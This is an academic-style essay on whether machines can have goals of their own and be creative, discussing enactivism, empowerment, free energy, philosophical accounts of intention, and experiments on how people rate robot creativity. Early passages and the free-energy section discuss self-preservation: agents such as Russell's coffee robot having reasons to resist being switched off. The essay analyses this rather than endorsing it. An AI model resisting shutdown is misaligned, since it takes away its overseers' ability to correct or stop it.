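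On the 2017 account, a machine with no concern for its own existence has no goals of its own. This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine that has its own goals but is indifferent to permanent shutdown. A machine with its own goals would not necessarily resist shutdown at any cost, since the account doesn't say that concern for its own existence must outweigh everything else. People have this concern too, and some of them still give their lives for others.

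However, an agent's resistance to being switched off is poor evidence that its goals are its own. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off, even though its goal came entirely from someone else. Acting without instructions also doesn't show that a machine maintains its own identity. A software agent might work unsupervised for a week and be autonomous in the everyday sense, but it lacks constitutive autonomy, since someone can pause it for a month and resume it unchanged. A bacterium cannot carry out even a simple errand, but it has constitutive autonomy because it continually rebuilds itself.

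### What the designer still has to supply

Guckelsberger and Salge state that maximising empowerment does not make an agent precarious. It can only help an already precarious agent continue to exist.

They also assume that the agent has a boundary. Anyone can calculate empowerment for a robot, for its left arm, or for the robot together with its charging station, by deciding which signals count as actions and which as sensations. This flexibility is useful to an engineer, but because of it, a positive score is not enough to establish that there is a self to maintain. Maturana and Varela required an autopoietic system to establish itself as a concrete unity, and Guckelsberger and Salge concede that they have not shown that their agent does this.

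A person also chose empowerment as the measure. Guckelsberger and Salge reply that it is "sufficiently intrinsic" because an agent can compute it from its own sensors and actuators, it refers to no particular task, and it does not depend on what the sensor readings mean to a designer. They argue that when a precarious agent uses empowerment, its evaluations reflect the maintenance of its own identity. This reply is fair if a goal that comes from outside an agent can still be the agent's own, as human hunger suggests. But it depends entirely on the agent being precarious, and empowerment cannot make it so. If a robot loses nothing by failing, a drive for empowerment is no more its own than the taste for moderately novel tunes is in Curious Whispers.

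Guckelsberger and Salge suggest another route, which they call second-order engineering. A designer would set up an environment in which self-maintaining agents emerge and happen to behave as if they were maximising empowerment, instead of writing empowerment into an agent directly. This fits enactivism better because the agent would form its own boundary, and empowerment would only guide the choice of environment. They did not build such an environment, and they say it is unclear whether an agent that emerged this way would maintain its boundary.

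### Free energy as an alternative

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is another candidate for the mathematics of self-maintenance. It starts from the fact that a living thing stays within a small range of its possible states. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water, so being on land is an improbable state for it. Friston calls this improbability surprise and measures it as −log *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of sensory state *s* for that kind of system. An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can instead reduce free energy, which is never lower than surprise and depends only on its sensory and internal states.

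*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) asks whether the free energy principle could model agents that are the source of their own values. Froese also set the two enactive conditions with Ziemke. The principle alone cannot settle the question, because its equations also fit two pendulums that swing into step on a shared beam. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore reserve the term "adaptive active inference" for systems that choose among sequences of actions by the free energy they expect each to produce. Such a system balances reaching the states it prefers against learning about its surroundings. Their main example is a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley, which switches between swimming forward and tumbling as the value of each changes.

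An agent that maximises empowerment seeks states from which many futures are possible, whereas one that minimises free energy seeks the particular states it expects. Whether a free-energy agent would avoid its off switch therefore depends on what it expects. Friston holds that an organism's model is organised around the expectation that the organism will continue to exist, and an agent with that expectation would have a reason to resist being switched off.

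Kiverstein and colleagues answer two objections to combining the free energy principle with enactivism. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that organisms keep changing which states are possible for them, as a caterpillar does in metamorphosis, while a system that always returns to the same states keeps no trace of its history. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that for a class of simple systems the mathematics holds only if agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, but an agent is supposed to be the one regulating that relationship. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the models are idealisations, and that a real system can depart from them for a time while fitting them on average. They conclude that it is too soon to call the principle incompatible with enactivism, but they leave the formal models that would support this to future work.

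The reply may justify using free energy to describe agents, but it does not make free energy a test of whether a system's goals are its own. Equations that also fit a pendulum cannot show by themselves that anything matters to a system. Kiverstein and colleagues accept a similar distinction, using enactivism to explain where meaning comes from and the free energy principle to supply the formal tools.

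They also report that engineers have found it difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves, and they favour the easier target of a robot that acquires habits. A habit such as drinking coffee every morning sustains itself through repetition and fades without it, so it is precarious in its own way. The robot could evaluate situations by whether they help to sustain its habits, which would give it norms that nobody had specified individually. But the robot would still exist after losing a habit, so the 2017 criterion would have to apply to the habit rather than the whole robot.

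### Whether a simulated agent could qualify

The agents of 2014 and the simulated bacterium exist only in software. Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment and Computational Creativity*, offer a reason to exclude them. They searched a decade of papers from the field's main conference for words related to "embodiment", found 99 papers, and analysed the 36 that used the idea substantially and non-metaphorically. They sorted the systems by type of body, including simulated bodies, physical bodies, and bodies resembling an animal or a person. The most demanding type, organismic embodiment, requires organisational closure. Of the four papers that involved it, three concerned human beings and only the 2017 "why" paper applied it to machines.

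Guckelsberger and colleagues reserve this type of agent for physical systems, because closure depends on physical forces that pose a real threat to a system's organisation. On that view, a simulated agent cannot qualify, however well it regulates itself. This is stricter than Varela's definition of closure, which allows any material. A defender of simulated agents could say that a pattern inside a simulation also ceases to exist when its processes fail, whatever the computer is made of.

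I think the restriction is nonetheless reasonable for agents like those of 2014, whose "death" was an entry in a table. The computer would have kept their data intact whatever they did, and a programmer could have removed death by changing one rule. It is harder to judge a simulated cell whose boundary persists only because its simulated chemistry keeps rebuilding it. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that a simulation may model autonomy without having it, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent, but they leave the question open. Froese and Shigeru Taguchi go further and argue that in a fully deterministic simulation, meaning cannot affect what an agent does.

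### Games, attractor networks and autotelic AI

Guckelsberger's later work moved towards systems that are easier to build. His 2020 doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, uses empowerment to drive game characters that support or challenge a partner and respond creatively when their abilities or the game world change. He ran two observational studies on a game made for the purpose to explore what the characters could do. Such characters can improvise without a script for each situation, but their continued existence does not depend on how well they do, because a player can restart the game.

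Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, looked for creativity in an even simpler system. A Hopfield network consists of units that are each on or off, with connections that push pairs of units towards the same state or opposite states. From any starting pattern, the network settles into a stable one, called an attractor, which satisfies some of these constraints and violates others. In their version, the network also strengthens the connections between units in the same state and weakens the others. Over many restarts from random patterns, it can learn to reach better attractors than any it visited before.

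Weber and colleagues call an attractor novel if it lies outside the range the network reached before learning, and appropriate if the network settles on it consistently and it satisfies the constraints better than average. They tested a 100-unit network at 72 learning rates. At the best rate, the network had about a 65 percent chance of reaching a state better than 99.9 percent of those it found without learning. The network found nothing new in the time available if it learned too slowly, and if it learned too fast, its new states were unrelated to the original problem.

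They also argue that the network goes through a creative process, as defined by the psychologist Adam Green and colleagues. The definition requires attention to internal information, a goal that constrains the process, and a goal state not already in memory. None of these criteria requires self-maintenance. The experimenters supplied random numbers as the network's constraints, and the network loses nothing if it settles badly. Weber and colleagues compare a full reset to being struck by lightning, which an organism would be unlikely to survive once, let alone a thousand times.

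So Guckelsberger and Froese, who had each tied an agent's goals to its survival, co-authored an account of creativity that doesn't require this tie. They may not have changed their minds, because Weber and colleagues leave room for a further requirement of intentionality, which they say would concern where the system's values come from. But unlike the 2017 model, their account allows a process to be creative in this minimal sense even if the system has no stake in the result.

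Guckelsberger now leads a group at Aalto University that studies autotelic behaviour, meaning behaviour that is rewarding in itself. Aalto University's *Autotelic Creative Artificial Intelligence*, a project that runs from September 2025 to August 2029, aims to develop AI that is creative in ways different from people and does not depend on human examples. Artists will help guide the project through exhibitions about hopeful and alarming futures. Aalto University's *Autotelic Interaction Research* lists the group's 2026 publications, which include a plan for a review of what researchers mean by creative autonomy in people and machines. Independence from human data would answer the complaint that current systems mimic people, but it would not make a machine precarious, because a program could learn without human examples and still not care whether it was turned on again.

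## Whether creativity requires goals of one's own, and how people judge it

A program that loses nothing when someone turns it off can still produce work that people admire. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program could be creative, and much of their disagreement is about the role of an agent's intentions.

### Spilled paint

The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who walks through a studio and knocks over some paints, which land on a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. Gaut would not call the person creative, because the picture came about by luck. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that a creative agent must act towards a goal that it consciously represents and desires. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) calls this requirement the "intentional agency condition". The paper sets out the case for the condition at length, but rejects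 it.

Gaut applies the same reasoning to a tree, which may grow an elegant canopy but has no beliefs or desires, and so does not act at all. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes think it would be nonsense to call a sunset creative. They also argue that to call people creative is to praise them, and that people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for. Their 2021 article *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* shows readers a series of striking pictures before revealing that a neural network made them. Paul and Stokes expect readers to go on admiring the pictures but to hesitate to call the program creative.

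The spilled-paint case convincingly rules out luck, but it doesn't show that creativity requires conscious intention, because a process can be free of luck without anyone consciously intending its result. Margaret Boden and the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan have both argued that most artists don't usually pursue conscious intentions while they create. A songwriter with twenty years of practice, for example, may think of a melody without trying to. Gaut's side can reply that the songwriter recognised the melody as good and decided to keep it. But the person who spilled the paint could also recognise the canvas as good and decide to exhibit it.

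Guckelsberger and colleagues do not require consciousness. Their cell that breaks down a poison would fail Gaut's test, as the tree does, but it is adaptively creative because its response is new and keeps it alive. They require self-maintenance only for intentional agency, and they do not require all creativity to involve goals of one's own. They regard creativity as an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people will keep disagreeing about its proper use, and they encourage notions of creativity in which values come from outside the system or play no part.

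This view is more tolerant than their opening interrogation suggests, because there they call it valid to deny that a machine is creative if it cannot account for its own goals. The two claims are consistent if the questioner means "creative in its own right". Their argument does not justify refusing to call the machine creative in any sense.

### Other places to look for a machine's intentions

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the least demanding account of machine intention. An observer takes the stance by treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, which is justified if it helps predict what the system does. Dennett's best argument is that people treat one another this way too, without direct knowledge of anyone else's mental states. By this test, The Painting Fool wanted a bleary portrait, because assuming that it did lets an observer predict which image filter it would pick.

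Guckelsberger and colleagues object that an observer could take this stance towards any system. They follow Froese and Ziemke in limiting intentional agency to systems that share some essential characteristics with living organisms. An observer taking the stance also can't tell a system's own goals from those it was given, since the prediction works equally well either way.

Dan Ventura, who helped to build the 2013 version of The Painting Fool, sets a stricter condition for intention. According to Botelho (2021) in *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation*, he considers a system intentional if its internal process correlates with its products and it can explain the products by citing this correlation. He accepts that calling a system intentional on the basis of goals its designer may have given it is not entirely satisfactory. One suggested improvement is to add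 a higher level of the program that is creative about how the lower level works, which would put more distance between the system and its designer.

Simo Linkola, Anna Kantosalo, Tomi Männistö and Hannu Toivonen developed a similar idea in more detail. Their "meta-creative" systems contain manager components that monitor and adjust other components. Such a system can be aware of its products, how it generates them, its goals, and even its own self-awareness. For example, a painting program might detect that its portraits had become repetitive, trace the problem to its choice of filters, and change its method or goal, so that its programmer no longer controlled the pictures it made.

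A programmer probably decided that repetition was bad, but that alone does not disqualify the goal from being the program's own. Guckelsberger and colleagues object more convincingly that the program could replace all its goals with nothing at stake for itself. A bacterium cannot reflect on its goals or revise them, but it dies if it fails. Humans can usually revise some of their goals and also have something to lose, so the human case doesn't settle which of the two makes a goal one's own. The 2017 argument supports having something to lose, but leaves open whether control over one's goals is also required.

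In another paper, Botelho and three co-authors proposed that a program could work out which goals could have caused its past behaviour if it had been an intentional agent all along, and then adopt those goals. If The Painting Fool did this, it might infer that its goal had always been to seem creative.

### Creative ability instead of intention

Pearson and colleagues think that generative AI has made it hard to keep intentional agency as a condition of creativity. Such systems produce new and valuable work on request, so the results are hardly accidental, and a growing number of experts call the systems creative while denying that they are conscious. Anyone who defends the condition must say that these experts are misusing the word "creative".

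Pearson and colleagues tried to show that the usage is spreading by counting how often the phrase "creative AI" appeared in books and online news up to 2022, alongside "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". "Creative AI" rose sharply in books from about 2017. They concede that some of these passages may deny that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for use in creative work, so the counts are weak evidence. The experts who consider AI creative but explicitly deny that it is conscious are a more serious problem for the condition, though its defenders can still say that the experts are wrong.

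Judging by the product alone would avoid the problem, but then the person who spilled the paint would count as creative. Langland-Hassan proposes a middle position. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the strings harmonise, which is no accident even if the player intended nothing. In a similar sense, training tunes a neural network and a lifetime of experience tunes a songwriter.

Pearson and colleagues think that tuning is not enough. A machine that made one good painting and then broke down might have been lucky, and if it kept making the same painting, its work would soon stop being novel. They therefore define creativity as an ability. A creative agent, because of how it is organised, has produced something new and valuable and could do so again without relying on chance. Nobody can observe this organisation directly, so people infer it from signs, none of them necessary,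 such as repeated success, a design meant for the purpose, adaptation to obstacles, or a stated intention.

The account explains why intention seems important, though it does not require intention. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but she planned it and solved many smaller problems along the way, so readers can infer that she could have written another. The account also fits the spilled paint case, since nobody would expect another stumble to produce a masterpiece. It does not explain why an agent creates, nor is it meant to. A system could have the full ability and use it only for other people's purposes. Pearson and colleagues therefore contradict Gaut but not the 2017 model.

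Pearson and colleagues misplace the 2017 paper, however, by citing it among works which hold that AI systems can have intentional agency without consciousness and "need only be constitutionally goal-oriented". The 2017 conditions don't include consciousness, but they do require constitutive autonomy and adaptivity as well as a goal. Guckelsberger and colleagues reject both The Painting Fool, which aims at an adjective, and the robot Shimon, which aims to accompany a pianist. Pearson and colleagues also trace the view to Dennett, but Guckelsberger and colleagues explicitly contrast his stance with their own. A reader who relied on the citation might think that a language model qualifies because it pursues the tasks it is given, but the 2017 conditions exclude it.

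### An algorithm from an AI model

If the cost of each possible cable link between towns is known, the cheapest set of links that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Song, Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman, gives a method that finds it without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

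The algorithm is new to the field and valuable by the field's standards, and the model's motives could not make it slower or less original. However, the goal came from people. If the model answered questions truthfully, it might explain a step in the algorithm by saying that it saves time. If asked why saving time matters, it would have to cite the researchers who posed the problem. A mathematician hired by a company to solve the same problem would also be working towards someone else's goal, but the mathematician has a living to earn, while the model would have lost nothing by failing.

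On the 2017 account, the model is not an intentional agent, and the algorithm does not show adaptive creativity because it does nothing to preserve the model. Guckelsberger and colleagues can still call the work creative by human values.

Under the stricter intentional agency condition, the model is not creative unless it consciously represents its goals. If it doesn't, it is difficult to say whose creativity produced the algorithm. Khanna, Putterman and Song consciously wanted a result, but they credit the model with the main ideas. Those on Gaut's side could divide the credit among the model's developers and the many people whose mathematics it learned from. Pearson and colleagues answer proposals of this kind by pointing out that none of those people could foresee what the system would produce. The remaining option is to say that no creativity was involved. This is consistent, but people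 would then have to deny that the model was creative, even though they would readily call a student creative for having the same ideas.

Dennett could credit the model with an intention if assuming it was trying to reduce the number of steps helps predict what it does. For Ventura or Linkola, the answer would depend on whether the model can truthfully explain how it reached its result, or revise its own methods, and the finished algorithm isn't enough to establish either. Pearson and colleagues would find the decision easiest, because the algorithm has to work on every network, which requires many ideas to fit together, so it is very unlikely to be a fluke.

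### Embodiment distance

People may credit a machine with creativity although it has no goals of its own, but they might also fail to credit a system that does have them. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect such failures because of embodiment distance, the difference in body, senses and needs between a system and the person judging it. A system's values depend on its body, and so do human tastes. For example, a robot that draws its energy from vibrations might rearrange the objects on a floor so that the floor shakes more. A human visitor would see a mess, while another robot of the same type might see a great improvement.

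Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton propose that people should judge a system's creativity from the system's own perspective, but leave open whether this is possible. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that outsiders may be unable to know what it is like to be another creature, though researchers might be able to inspect an artificial agent to find out how it evaluates its surroundings. Often, neither knowing what it is like to be the system nor inspecting it seems necessary. A microbiologist has a body nothing like a bacterium's but can tell that breaking down a poison keeps the bacterium alive. People may therefore overlook creativity in such systems mainly because they don't know what the systems need, which is easier to remedy than a difference in bodies.

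Embodiment distance leads to a second prediction about building machines. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human-like thought in a machine would require a human-like body. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider this requirement no obstacle to minimal agents but a serious one to human-like creativity. If the prediction is about products, the spanning tree algorithm is evidence against it, since a model without a human body had ideas that human experts could follow and tidy up. The algorithm is weaker evidence against a prediction about values, because the model learned from texts by people with bodies, and its sense of what makes a good algorithm may come from theirs.

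### How people rate creative machines

A direct test of whether people overlook unfamiliar creativity would need a machine that maintains itself. In *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?*, Linkola, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2022) note that a self-maintaining body might be hard to realise within the time frame of an experiment. Researchers have instead studied how a machine's apparent agency and its body affect the creativity people attribute to it. The group's 2021 review had found no experiments with general results on the body's effect.

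Jordanous and Keller's 2016 study, on which the 2017 paper relied, identified the characteristic words in a corpus of academic papers on creativity and grouped them into fourteen components, one of which includes intention. This is good evidence that people who write about creativity associate it with intention. The study didn't present a machine to an audience, so it doesn't show how people would react to one that lacked intentions.

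Moruzzi (2022), in *The (Artificial) Physicality of Creativity*, describes an online survey of 161 people in July 2021. Nearly all of them had been to university, most to study humanities. Each read two short stories, one about painting a canvas and one about discovering a vaccine, and rated how creative the process was. The actor could be a person, an AI, two people, or a person with an AI. Moruzzi (2022), in *Perceptions of Creativity in Artistic and Scientific Processes*, gives the scale as −3 to +3 and reports that the results did not support the prediction that people would resist machine creativity less in science than in art. Over both stories, the AI scored 0.98 points lower than a single person who did the same thing. Two people working together scored 0.68 points lower than a single person, so doubts about machines don't explain every lower score. An AI with robotic arms scored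 0.18 points lower than a software-only AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

Some participants gave reasons close to the philosophers'. One compared the robot to a child who spills paint in a pleasing pattern. Another described it as only an extension of the researchers' intentions and goals, the same complaint made about The Painting Fool in 2017.

In *Creative Agents*, Moruzzi (2022) found that the more agency people attributed to an actor, the more creative they thought the process was. This is not clear support for the intentional agency condition, because the actor without agency in the painting story seemed to depend more on luck as well as to have less of a goal. It picked colours at random and suddenly stopped, while the actor with agency chose its colours and decided when the picture was finished. Pearson and colleagues would therefore also predict lower ratings for the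 actor without agency. The survey also took place before most people had used generative AI, and people may answer differently now.

Guckelsberger's group ran an experiment with real machines. Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues, in *From Product to Producer* (2025), had 60 people rate still-life drawings that they believed two robots had made autonomously. One robot was a mechanical pen plotter, and the other was an arm that moved somewhat like a limb. Participants first rated two finished drawings. They then watched videos of two more drawings taking shape, filmed from below so that the robot was out of sight. Finally they sat in front of each robot while it drew. These were the average creativity ratings, out of 100:

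| What participants had seen | Plotter | Robot arm | Both robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 49.5 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| Drawing and video of the process | 53.7 | 51.9 | 52.8 |
| Drawing, process and robot | 59.9 | 57.2 | 58.5 |

The rise from one stage to the next was statistically significant, but everyone went through the stages in the same order, so growing familiarity with the task may explain part of it. The type of robot made no significant difference (p = 0.059). The plotter scored slightly higher than the arm, although participants found the arm more animate and likeable. Benítez Sandoval, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Creative Interactions (HRCI)*, had a small humanoid robot tell stories. Its movements similarly affected how animate and likeable it seemed but had no significant main effect on participants' scores. A more lifelike body thus did not make a robot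 seem more creative in either experiment. Neither result is strong evidence against embodiment distance, which concerns the needs and values of systems that have their own.

A human artist made the drawings in Pennanen and colleagues' experiment, and the robots replayed them from a script. The group did this to keep the creative process the same while varying what people saw. The ten-point rise in ratings was therefore for machines that did not choose what they drew. In the 2017 model, whether a machine's goals are its own depends on whether it must keep acting to continue existing. People can't tell this from what they see or are told, which is all they can rate. A better survey would not fix this, since participants could all agree that a robot had its own goals and still be wrong.

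In Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?*, Guckelsberger asks whether the finding also applies to how people perceive other people. If it does, a painter could seem more creative by letting visitors into the studio, without changing the paintings or the reasons for making them.
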